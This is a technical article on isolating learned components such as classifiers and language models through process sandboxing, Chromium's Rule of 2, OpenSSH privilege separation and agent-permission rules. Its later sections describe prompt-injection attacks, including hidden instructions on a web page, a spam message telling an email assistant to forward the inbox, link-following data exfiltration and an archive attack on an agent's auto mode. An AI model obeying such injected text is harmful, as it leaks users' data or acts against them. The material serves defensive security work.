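# Isolating learned advisory components: process separation, data minimisation and information leakage

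## Learned advisors, host programs and processes

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Web browsers, compilers and editors now contain many of them. Most do a narrow job, such as classifying an input, ranking a list, predicting a number or proposing text, and ordinary code then decides what to do with the result. Isolating such a component means limiting how much of the program's data it sees and how much its answers can affect what the program does. Engineers do this mainly by running it in a separate, restricted process, giving it little data and allowing it only a few possible answers. Most of these techniques are older than learned components. Operating-systems researchers worked out the principles by the 1970s, and browser makers later applied them to the code that draws web pages.

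### Advisors, controllers and plug-ins

An advisor is a learned component that makes recommendations, which other code may accept, check or ignore. The host is the program that consults the advisor and has the authority to act. This definition specifies the advisor's role, but not how it works internally or where it runs.

A browser, for example, may use a classifier to detect phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to collect passwords. The Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021) explains that Chrome compares signals about every newly opened page with those of phishing sites. A compiler may use a model to decide whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's body (inlining). *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds such a model to the LLVM compiler, where the model outputs yes or no and hand-written code does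 the copying. A browser may also use a language model to summarise the page on screen. The output is then free text, and it is usually the reader who acts on it.

A controller, unlike an advisor, acts directly. Google has used both to cool its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a 2016 system that recommended cooling settings, which human operators vetted and carried out. The operators found this too much work. The 2018 successor takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would change energy use, and sends the best ones to the data centre. A local control system still checks them against its own safety limits, so the distinction between advisor and controller isn't exact. A useful test is whether the system's output takes effect if nobody objects. The 2018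 system's instructions do, unless they break a limit, whereas operators had to act on the 2016 system's recommendations.

By that test, a host can turn an advisor into a controller without changing the model, just by acting on every answer. Accounts of Chrome's phishing classifier disagree about whether Chrome does this. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) studied the source code of versions from 2019 to 2023 and reported in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* that the browser shows a warning once a model's score passes a threshold. Daniel Rubery disputed this on the Chromium developers' mailing list, in a reply to Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025), *How visual model in client-side detection works?* According to him, a high score makes the browser send data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's server-side service, and the user sees a warning only if the server also classifies the page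 as phishing. Rubery writes as one of the feature's designers, and his account is more recent. If he is right, Chrome's models are advisors.

A plug-in is code that a program loads to extend itself, and it typically shares the host's powers. The editor VS Code runs its extensions in a separate process, which VS Code's *Our Approach to Extensibility* explains as a stability measure: a misbehaving extension should not slow the editor down. But according to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, that process has the same permissions as the editor, including reading and writing files, making network requests and running other programs. A separate process alone therefore removes none of these powers. An advisor can also be a plug-in. According to LLVM's *InlineAdvisor.h*, the compiler can load its inlining advisor this way, and a component that only answers yes or no then runs with all of the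 compiler's access.

### Weights, processes and messages

A trained model has two parts, which fail in different ways. The weights are numbers set by training, sometimes billions of them. The inference code is the program that combines the weights with an input to compute an answer. It is ordinary software, usually written in a memory-unsafe language such as C++, where the programmer must keep every read and write within bounds. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* notes that a model file may also describe a graph of operations to run, so loading a stranger's model is closer to running a small program than to opening a table of numbers.

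An operating system runs each program as a process. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a textbook chapter on how operating systems protect programs from one another, defines a process as a running program with restricted rights. Each process has its own address space, the range of memory that its instructions can reach, and the processor refuses any access outside it. A bug in one process therefore cannot overwrite another's data, and one process can crash while the others keep running. To do anything beyond computing on its own memory, such as opening a file, a process has to make a system call. This special instruction hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a fixed entry point, and the kernel checks whether the request is allowed.

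An ordinary process can still do a lot of damage, because the kernel lets it do most things that the user could do. A sandbox removes most of those powers. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* explains that on Windows, code cannot reach the disk, keyboard or screen without a system call. Most system calls involve a security check, and the sandbox arranges for those checks to fail. The sandbox works on whole processes, so engineers must first move anything they want to sandbox into a process of its own. According to Chromium's sandbox documentation, the smallest arrangement has one sandboxed process and one privileged process, the broker, which starts the sandboxed process and performs permitted operations for it.

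An advisor restricted to computation still has to receive input and return a recommendation. Separate processes do this through inter-process communication (IPC), which means sending each other messages. In Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture*, the main browser process and the renderers, which handle web content, exchange messages through a system named Mojo. An attacker who has taken over the sandboxed process can try to escape through the IPC channel, since a bug in the receiving code could give them control of the privileged process. Chromium's engineers accept this risk because a correct message-passing layer is much easier to write and analyse than a correct browser engine.

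Prompt injection is text in the input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It affects only models that take instructions as text, because they receive their instructions and the material they should work on in the same form and may fail to keep them apart. The attack needs no memory error or forbidden system call. For example, a fraudulent shop could include a line on its web page, in white letters on a white background, telling any summarising model to describe the shop as trustworthy.

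### Least privilege

The standard argument for restricting a component that only gives advice is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", wording that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a university course. Their two main reasons were that the restriction limits the damage from an accident or error and that it reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

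Both reasons apply even when no one suspects the component of being malicious. A phishing classifier needs only some facts about one page and a way to return a label. If it runs inside the browser's main process, it can also reach the user's files, the network, other open tabs and saved passwords, because code within one process shares one memory and one set of permissions.

Applying least privilege within a single program is called compartmentalisation. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems in *SoK*, and concluded that compartmentalisation is still far from common engineering practice. They describe three ways of distributing trust. A sandbox reduces the privileges of an untrusted part to protect the rest of the program. A "safebox" protects one trusted part, such as the code that holds cryptographic keys, by reducing the privileges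 of everything else. Under mutual distrust, neither side has power over the other. An advisor mostly needs a sandbox, but if its model was trained on the user's own data, the weights may contain personal information. Chromium's engineers want such weights treated like any other sensitive data, which is a reason to protect the model from the rest of the program too.

### How an advisor can do harm

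Lefeuvre and colleagues list the main properties that a boundary between components can enforce. Integrity means that code inside the boundary cannot write outside it, confidentiality that it cannot read outside it, and availability that it cannot stop the other components from running. These properties restrict what code can reach but do not ensure that its answers are true, so a process boundary protects well against some of the harms an advisor can do but hardly at all against false answers.

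A sandbox helps most when the inference code has a memory flaw. Suppose the classifier decodes a page's images before scoring them, and the decoder uses a length written in the image file without checking it. An attacker who writes a false length may get the code to write past the end of its buffer and, with some skill, to run the attacker's own instructions. In the browser's main process, the attacker would then have access to everything the browser can access. In a sandbox, the attacker gets processor time, the data the advisor had received, control of the advisor's answers and one end of an IPC channel, but cannot install malware in the user's account or read arbitrary files, at least while the kernel has no exploitable bug. Chromium requires a sandbox for any model that processes untrustworthy complex data, as part of its "Rule of 2" on combining hostile input, unsafe languages and high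 privilege.

Hostile input can steer a model's output even when the model's code has no flaws. Chromium's engineers tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and therefore not to use a model to sanitise untrusted data. Attacks on phishing detection can be simple. Chrome abandoned classification if extracting a page's features took more than 500 milliseconds, and Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could escape detection by adding an excessive number of elements to the page. A process boundary does not defend against such manipulation, because the channel is designed to pass well-formed messages, and a wrong label or a summary that repeats what an injected prompt dictated is still well-formed.

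An attacker can poison a model before it runs, by planting misleading examples in the training data or by swapping the weights file. A badly trained model can have similar effects without an attacker. The process boundary helps if the file itself is dangerous, for instance because it calls for operations that exploit the inference code, but not if the model runs correctly and has learned to pass certain pages it should flag. Chromium's engineers treat a model that arrives through a verified route, such as the browser's own component updater, as being as safe as other Chrome code. Verifying the route rules out a swapped file but not poisoned training data. If a model turns out to be bad after release, the server can send a deliberately empty update, which makes Chromium's phishing code discard the model on disk and remove it from the renderer processes.

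Learned advisors also make ordinary errors, and Chrome's phishing classifier is an example. In May 2020 Pourmohamad and colleagues visited 300 known phishing sites. Only 66% reached classification, and the classifier recognised 14% of those, or about 28 sites. Most of the failures to reach classification weren't caused by attackers. The most common cause was that the model failed to load (37% of these cases), and trouble extracting the page's structure accounted for another 11%. These figures are old. Google later added a model that analyses the page's appearance, and by April 2023 about half of the test sites that didn't hide from Google's crawlers reached the blocklist within a week. The study also didn't measure false alarms.

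A process boundary helps when a learned component crashes, because the browser survives and needs only a rule for what to do without an answer. It does not correct a wrong label, so the host has to deal with that kind of error. In Chrome, as Rubery describes it, lightweight models on the device are meant to miss little, though the 2020 figures fall well short of that aim, and the server makes a second, more careful check before anyone sees a warning. For generated text, Chromium's engineers want users to know that a model wrote it, and to have a chance to review anything written on their behalf before it goes to a third party.

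### The phishing example

A simplified, invented phishing classifier illustrates the design choices. The host is a browser, and the classifier is its advisor. Each time the user opens a page, the browser sends the advisor some information about the page, and the advisor returns one of four labels: *safe*, *suspicious*, *phishing* or *unknown*. It returns *unknown* when it has too little information to judge. Only the browser decides whether to warn the user, block the page, consult another service or do nothing.

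What it sends could be any of these:

- The whole page, with text, markup and images. This includes whatever the site shows to a logged-in user, such as a bank balance or a private message.
- The address only. This identifies the page, and sometimes gives away more, since addresses can contain search terms or login tokens.
- A few numeric features, such as the number of password fields, the length of the address, and a 1 or 0 for whether the form sends its contents to a different site.

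Chrome's real models fall between the first and the last. One takes features drawn from the page's address, structure and wording, and the other takes visual features. Both return scores, whereas the invented advisor returns a label. Computing numeric features requires code that reads the hostile page, for example to count its password fields, and that code needs a sandbox as much as the advisor does.

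The choice of input determines what information the advisor receives. What it can affect depends on the set of labels and what the browser does with each one. A design can limit one of these well and the other badly. An advisor that reads whole pages has access to a great deal of information, but it changes almost nothing if the browser only logs its labels. Those labels might still leak a little of what the advisor read, a concern that goes back to Butler Lampson's work on customers who give private data to a service they don't trust. If the advisor instead receives only three numbers, and the browser blocks every page labelled *phishing*, it has very little information about the user but can still cut them off from their bank.

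## Deciding how much isolation a component needs

Creating a process takes substantial time and memory, particularly on Android, so a browser can't give every component its own. A phishing advisor that reads three numbers needs less protection than one that decodes a page's images. Chromium's developers use a short rule to decide which code needs a sandbox, and have extended it to learned models.

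### The Rule of 2

Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may combine at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that have all three. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Chromium Docs* that the project added the rule in 2019. The rule mainly targets memory errors. In March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public bugs of Critical severity were obviously due to memory corruption.

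Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a non-trivial grammar. A grammar is the set of rules that define well-formed data. A PNG image has a complicated grammar, while a block of raw pixels with a stated size has a simple one. Complicated formats are dangerous because the code that reads them branches on the bytes it finds, which gives an attacker chances to influence what runs next. Any computer on the internet is an untrustworthy source unless the browser has evidence of its identity and a reason to trust it.

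An unsafe language is one without memory safety, such as C, C++ or assembly. Rust, Java, Python, JavaScript, Go, Kotlin and Swift count as safe. Rust lets programmers bypass its memory-safety guarantees in marked blocks, and Chromium accepts these only if they are small, documented and reachable only through a safe interface. Wrapping unsafe code in a safe language doesn't make it safe. Android's BitmapFactory is a Java class that passes images to C++ code, and Chromium treats it as unsafe. By the same reasoning, a Python program that calls a C++ inference library is still running unsafe code.

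High privilege is relative. Firmware and the operating system's kernel have the most, followed by programs that can do anything the user's account can do, such as the main browser process. Sandboxed utility processes, which do small jobs for the browser, have low privilege, as do renderers that each handle a single site. Some processes fall in between, such as the GPU process, which handles graphics. It counts as highly privileged under the Rule of 2, but Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a summary for AI tools that audit the code, describes it as sandboxed, though more weakly than a renderer. A sandboxed process can therefore still be highly privileged, so a developer has to check which powers the sandbox removes.

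A developer whose feature has all three properties can get rid of one in several ways:

- **Use a safe language.** Chromium replaced its C++ parser for JSON, a common text format for data, with one in Rust. The new parser may read untrusted data in the main browser process.
- **Reduce the privilege.** A sandboxed process handles the data and returns a well-formed message. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature analyses ZIP files this way. The browser still has to validate what comes back.
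- **Verify the source.** The browser checks cryptographic proof that the data comes from an organisation it trusts. A large file can travel over an untrusted route if its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, arrives over a trusted one.
- **Normalise the input.** A sandboxed process converts the data to a much simpler format before privileged code touches it, for instance by turning a PNG into raw pixels. Even if a malicious image takes over the decoder, the browser only has to read a bitmap.

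Normalisation has limited use because few formats are simple enough. Chromium also makes exceptions to the Rule of 2 for some heavily tested C++ code, including RE2, a library that searches text for patterns. Some older code breaks the rule. The Rule of 2 documentation gives the example of the network process on Windows, which handles plenty of untrustworthy data in C++ without a sandbox by default, though *Security for Agents* lists the network process as sandboxed.

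### Applying the rule to models

The main security goals in Chromium's guidelines for large models are to stop attackers from running code of their choice and to stop one site from learning the user's information from another. Hiding the weights or predictions from the user is not a goal, since the Chromium project considers this infeasible for a model that runs on the user's own device.

The guidelines treat inference code like any other memory-unsafe code. Besides the arithmetic, a model's pipeline may include convenience functions that decode images, audio or video, and this decoding must run in a sandbox. The developer can either sandbox the whole model or decode the file in a sandbox first and pass the result to the model in a safe format.

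Chromium doesn't count text processing as complex if the code only splits a string into tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model works on) and then runs inference. This exception is based on how hard the code is to get right, and the text of a web page still comes from an untrustworthy source. For any model exposed to untrustworthy input, Chromium's guidelines recommend using a tight sandbox, checking the size and format of the input, limiting the size of the output, and disabling custom operations that might parse complex data.

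If we assume that an attacker who controls any input controls all of the output, that also affects how the receiving code must handle the output. Suppose a model reads a page and returns HTML. An attacker who wrote one paragraph of that page may be able to choose every byte of the HTML, so the browser has to parse it in a sandbox, as it would HTML from the web. An array of numbers or one of the hypothetical phishing advisor's four labels doesn't need a sandboxed parser.

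The same assumption explains why a model cannot sanitise data. Normalising an image works because the browser can check that the output is a plain bitmap, whatever happened inside the decoder. A model that removes malicious instructions from text also returns text, and the browser has no simple way to check whether the attacker chose it.

Once a model's provenance is verified, it can be treated as being as safe as Chromium's other code, and where it may run then depends on what it does and how safe its data is. An image model from Google's servers still needs a sandbox if it decodes images from the web. A model from a website is itself an untrustworthy input, so under Chromium's guidelines a trusted process should manage its hosting and limit it to the right set of operations.

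The table applies this to four cases. It assumes that the inference code is in C++ and that the browser's maker supplies the model, except in the last row.

| Component | What an attacker may control | Where it may run | How to treat the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model that reads page text | The text | A sandbox is advisable, and becomes mandatory if the code also parses markup or another complex format | As untrusted text from the web |
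| Signed model that receives only numbers | The values, if they describe a hostile page, but not their format | The main browser process is acceptable | Safe to read, but possibly an answer the attacker wanted |
| Image model that parses files | Every byte of the file | The file decoder needs a sandbox, with or without the rest of the model | As untrusted, even if it is only a score |
| Model whose weights a website supplies | The operations, the weights and probably the input | A sandbox, with a trusted process restricting the available operations | As content from that website |

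The translation model is the hardest to place. A strict reading of the Rule of 2 would put it in a sandbox because it processes text from strangers in C++, and only the exception for tokenising allows it to run outside one. A small change can also move a component to another row. If the translation feature starts accepting screenshots, its model has to process images and needs stricter isolation.

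### Protecting the advisor's data

The Rule of 2 protects the browser from a component. A component that holds private data may also need protection, and this affects the choice among Lefeuvre and colleagues' three trust models: sandbox, safebox and mutual distrust.

Suppose the phishing advisor receives whole pages, including the user's bank balance. A sandbox limits what a hijacked advisor can reach, but it doesn't stop other components from reading the advisor's memory. A safebox keeps those components out, but it is only enough if the advisor is trustworthy, which is a bad assumption for code that regularly reads hostile pages. Mutual distrust fits best here because it restricts both the advisor and the other components.

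There is little point in hiding the advisor's data from the main browser process, which supplied the data and started the advisor. Isolation is useful between the advisor and less trusted components, such as the renderers for other sites. The browser process and the operating system enforce this separation, so they are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

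A designer also has to decide how many advisor processes to run. Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish dividing a program by code, such as one library per compartment, from dividing it by data, such as one compartment per client. Using a single process for the phishing advisor divides the browser by code. This limits the damage from the library's bugs, but an attacker who hijacks the process from one page can read whatever it receives about the next. Running a separate advisor process for each site combines both kinds of division and prevents this, but requires more processes. Even without a hijack, Chromium's developers expect that a model shared between several uses could leak information about earlier inputs through side channels.

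### When safe code gives the attacker's answer

Suppose a team rewrites the phishing advisor's inference code in Rust, with no unsafe blocks. The Rule of 2 now allows the advisor to read whole pages in the main browser process, because the rewrite makes it much harder to take over the process. But an attacker can still change a phishing site's wording and layout until the advisor returns *safe*, as easily as before the rewrite.

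Chromium's engineers know about this limit. They wrote the rule mainly to reduce memory errors, partly so they could later focus more on logic errors. They similarly note that the RE2 library can safely run a hostile search pattern over hostile text, but that this doesn't make the matched text safe.

Under the *Chrome Security FAQ*, Chromium assesses bug reports by the harm that follows. Page content that controls an AI feature's output is not a security issue by itself, but it may become one if it leads to unintended actions or leaks information. Similarly, a phishing page that Safe Browsing fails to block is not generally a security bug unless the page was already on the blocklist. This is sensible for a bug tracker, because every classifier misses some pages. But a feature's designer has to work out in advance what harm could follow if a page controls the output.

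### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Two rules from 2025 address how much isolation agents need, where agents are language models that can use tools such as email or web search. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it out, even without a memory error to exploit.

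One of his examples is a GitHub tool for agents that could read both public bug reports, which anyone can file, and private code repositories. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, in a way that exposed the private material. External communication can be much less obvious. For example, if an agent's answer makes the browser load an image, the image's address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server.

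Willison recommends removing one of the three elements rather than trying to detect malicious instructions. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure, because an attacker can keep looking for the rest. His view of filters is supported by *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison summarises in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

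Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines the trifecta with Chromium's rule and covers harmful actions as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window (the text the model can read). If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

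Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer could block this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. Running the assistant in a test environment with no real data removes B. To restrict C, the developer could allow new messages only to trusted recipients, or require the user to check each draft. Each option has a drawback. For example, an assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders can't help with emails from strangers.

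An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to anything private, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. By that point it may have read malicious instructions, but it can no longer send the private data out. Starting a new session doesn't always remove untrustworthy input, because the agent may have saved text from a hostile page to a file that a later session reads.

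The resemblance to Chromium's rule is partly superficial, because a Chromium developer can keep both hostile input and high privilege by switching to a safe language. Agent developers have no equivalent option, since nobody can make a model reliably ignore injected instructions. They have to restrict the agent's input, access or power to act, or rely on supervision.

### Criticisms and later evidence

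Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to its original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the ability to change state. He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can therefore change only things that matter little to the user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

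Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than "choose two" suggests. Changing anything important now involves both B and C, so an agent that reads untrustworthy input cannot make important changes unsupervised. The rule also depends heavily on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive.

Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic's published test of its coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode, in which automated checks replace most of these requests, would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions.

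Automated approval did well in a separate test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 prepared scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that within weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to unpack an archive and run code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. The two results are compatible, because passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who studies it and tries something new. Automated checks seem much better than tired users, but they don't yet justify giving an agent all three properties.

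Cutting off communication often has the fewest drawbacks, and Willison generally prefers it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became widely available in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected instructions can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong.

The restriction has to cover every way the component can open a web address. Anthropic's Claude chatbot was limited to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links. *Agents Rule of Two* proposes a similar restriction for a travel assistant, so the assistant's developers would need to check for the same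 gap.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes the general problem in a system that confines coding agents to restricted compartments. The system controls where data can go but not what the data encodes, so a compartment that may read a secret and contact an outside server can send the secret out in encoded form. One remedy is to track data from the moment the agent reads it to any outgoing request. Another is never to give a compartment both sensitive data and a way to send data out. The second is stricter than Meta's rule, which allows the combination if all the input is trustworthy.

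There is a practical argument for the stricter policy. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for dangerous combinations of permissions in add-ons for agents. It treats private-data access and external communication as capabilities that a static check can find, but it examines exposure to untrusted content by running tests, because that exposure depends on how an attack arrives. The designer of an advisor that reads web pages can assume the exposure and concentrate on the other two.

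On that assumption, the phishing advisor that receives whole pages has A and B but almost none of C, because it can only return one of four labels to the browser. The browser can add some of C back if it contacts a server whenever the label is *suspicious*, because someone watching the network then learns a little about what the advisor read. An advisor that writes page summaries can leak far more if the browser automatically loads images or follows links in those summaries. Chrome requires a user action before its AI features follow links that could leak information. Neither the trifecta nor Meta's rule prevents a false *safe* label or a misleading summary, and Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's response from its rule.

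## How large C++ programs are split into processes

Developers who follow the Rule of 2 often have to move risky code into a sandboxed process. If the program began as a single process, they have to find every place where that code uses a file, a secret or a shared data structure, and replace the access with a message. OpenSSH, a C program much smaller than a browser, is a useful first example because its developers published what they changed and how much overhead this added.

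### OpenSSH's monitor

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. The server process for each connection used to keep superuser privileges, which give control of the whole machine, until the connection closed. It needed them for only a few jobs, such as checking passwords and signing with the server's private key. But the same process also decompressed and parsed data from strangers, so an attacker could exploit one memory error in the parsing code to take over the machine without ever logging in.

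*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting this process in two. A privileged process, the monitor, does the same job as the broker in a browser. It starts an unprivileged child, which handles all the network traffic. Before reading anything, the child switches to an otherwise unused user ID and makes an empty, read-only directory the root of its file system, so it cannot open any of the machine's files.

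When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor over a socket. The monitor checks the request's type against a table of the types allowed at that stage. At first, the child can request only key exchange parameters and a signature. Once the key exchange is over, it can only request a check of whether a user name is valid, and after that it can submit a password or public key. If the child requests anything else, the monitor terminates.

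The child process can request operations that use secrets, but it can't read the secrets themselves. To prove the server's identity, it sends a hash of the key exchange and receives a signature made with the private key. To check a password, it sends what the user typed and receives only whether the login succeeded. An attacker who takes over the child can still request a signature or guess passwords, but can't copy the key or the password database.

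Login was the hardest part to divide. After login, the child has to run as the user, but Unix has no portable way for an unprivileged process to change its identity. The child therefore packs up its state, including encryption keys, message counters and buffered data, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which takes on the user's identity and unpacks the state. The compression library caused the most trouble because its tables depend on everything sent so far. The developers wrote a memory allocator that keeps those tables in shared memory, at the same addresses, after the first child exits. The new child needs the monitor only to renew keys and manage terminals. To create a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the open file to the child.

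After the developers split OpenSSH into separate processes, about 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. This included packet handling, decompression and most of the encryption. Authentication, public-key operations and the monitor's 900 lines stayed privileged. The developers changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000.

Provos and colleagues estimated from the line counts that two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. They present this as a rough calculation, which assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known flaws is better evidence. The split would have limited the damage from three earlier flaws, including one in the zlib compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also limited the damage from two flaws discovered while they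 were writing.

Splitting the program had a negligible effect on performance. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and sending a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the reported measurement error. This result depends on where the program is split, because most of the data passes only through the child and the monitor receives only short requests.

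OpenSSH's developers are still refining the split. In 2025, *release 10.0* moved the authentication phase into a separate program, so the code that users can reach before logging in no longer shares an address space with the code that handles the rest of the connection. Since *release 10.5* (2026), the server checks whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key, which exposes less parsing code to users who haven't logged in. The developers also say they receive many security bug reports produced with AI. Other researchers have independently found some of the same bugs, so attackers can probably find them too, and the project now releases fixes more often.

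### Chromium's processes and broker

A browser has many more kinds of work to separate. Chromium gives each kind its own type of process, with a sandbox suited to the job:

| Process | Main job | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Manages windows and user data, and starts the other processes | None |
| Renderer | Runs a website's markup and scripts | Among the strongest |
| Utility | Does small jobs, such as unpacking an archive | Among the strongest, with exceptions |
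| Network | Sends and receives web traffic | Weaker |
| GPU | Draws using the graphics hardware | Weaker |

The network and GPU processes need direct access to resources that a renderer can do without. According to Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows*, some supporting processes may run without a sandbox, especially if developers have only recently moved their services out of the browser process. Developers can move code to a new process long before they restrict that process.

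In Chromium, the browser process is also the broker. *Sandbox*, Chromium's document on the Windows design, tells developers to treat sandboxed code as malicious from almost the moment it starts. The broker therefore sets each process's access rules before launching it and cannot add rules while the process runs. Access is refused unless a rule allows it. For example, a rule might let a process read files in a particular folder if their names match a pattern.

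Older code inside the sandbox may call the usual Windows function to open a file instead of going through the broker. Chromium patches such functions to forward the call to the broker, which checks the request and either carries it out or refuses it. This patching makes old code work in the sandbox, but it isn't a security measure. An attacker can skip the patched function and call the kernel directly, but the kernel will deny access because the process has no right to the file.

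### A message through Mojo

Most communication between Chromium's processes goes through Mojo. A developer declares an interface, which is a group of methods with the types of their arguments. Mojo's tools generate the C++ code that packs each call into a message and unpacks it at the other end. Messages can also carry open files. A process can call only the interfaces that Chromium makes available to it.

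Suppose a shop at a.com embeds a payment form from b.com. Scripts from the two sites can't read each other's data, but the web lets them exchange messages through a function named postMessage. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe the route such a message takes when the two sites run in separate renderers:

1. A script on the shop's page calls postMessage on the payment frame. The shop's renderer doesn't contain the payment document, only a stand-in object known as a proxy.
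2. The proxy calls a method of a Mojo interface, and the generated code packs the text, the sender's origin and the intended recipient into a message to the browser process.
3. The browser process unpacks the message and checks that this renderer may act for the origin it named.
4. The browser process looks up which document is in the frame now, and forwards the message to that document's renderer.
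5. The payment site's renderer delivers the text to the site's script.

The check in step 3 is necessary because an attacker who controls the shop's renderer can send any message, including one that claims to come from a bank. The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer may handle, so it doesn't need to rely on the claim. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes two such checks. A "jail" check stops a renderer that belongs to one site from getting another site's data, and a "citadel" check stops a renderer shared by several sites from getting the data of a site that requires its own process.

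Developers can test these checks without first breaking into a renderer. MojoJS lets a web page call Mojo methods from JavaScript, and Chromium recommends it for simulating a compromised renderer. The team behind the invented phishing advisor could similarly replace the advisor with a test program that sends oversized messages and labels that do not exist.

### Restrictions on Windows, Linux and macOS

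Chromium builds its sandboxes from the features that each operating system already has. The table lists the main ones for renderers.

| System | Mechanism | What the renderer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Restricted token | Access to nearly all files, registry keys and other objects with access controls |
| Windows | Job object | The clipboard, the ability to start other processes and control of system-wide settings |
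| Windows | Separate desktop | The ability to send messages to the user's windows or watch the user's input |
| Windows | Untrusted integrity level | Write access to almost anything at a higher level |
| Windows | Win32k lockdown | Access to a large part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics |
| Linux | Namespaces and an empty root directory | The network, the file system and the ability to see other processes |
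| Linux | Seccomp-BPF | System calls that the policy does not allow |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Every resource that the policy does not list |

On Windows, the restricted token makes the system's access checks fail. Windows checks a restricted process's request against two lists of identities, and both checks must succeed (Chromium Blog, 2008). Chrome puts only the NULL user on the second list, and nobody ever grants that user access. This works only for objects that have access controls. Drives in the old FAT format have none, so malicious code in a renderer could read and write files there if it guessed their paths. Windows can also use AppContainer to cut off a process's network access. Job objects could limit processor time and memory, but Chromium does not currently use them for this, so a hijacked process can still slow down the computer.

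On Linux, Chromium sandboxes processes with two layers. The first uses namespaces to give a process its own view of the system, without a network or other processes. The second uses seccomp-BPF, which runs a small filter program on every system call. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes the first layer as controlling access to resources and the second as reducing the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach. A filter alone is hard to get right because a call's effect can depend on more than the call itself. For example, the call that opens an ordinary file can also open an entry in the /proc directory, through which one process may interfere with another. The GPU process has to rely on seccomp-BPF for both layers.

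Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* warns that writing the filter also requires a complete list of the system calls the code might make, including those from libraries the developers didn't write. A rare call that testing misses can later crash or break the program. Chromium's developers would like to use Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism for restricting access to files, but they don't yet.

On macOS, a sandbox policy starts by denying everything and then lists exceptions. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* advises developers to begin with no exceptions, record what the system blocks, and decide whether the process should have direct access, ask the browser process for it, or do without it. Files opened before the restrictions take effect stay usable, so a process can open what it needs and then lock itself down. But this also creates a gap. Chromium's child processes used to run a warm-up phase outside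 the sandbox, during which Apple's libraries acquired an unknown set of resources. The design in *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* (kerrnel and rsesek, last updated January 2025) runs the warm-up phase inside the sandbox too.

### Site Isolation and its cost

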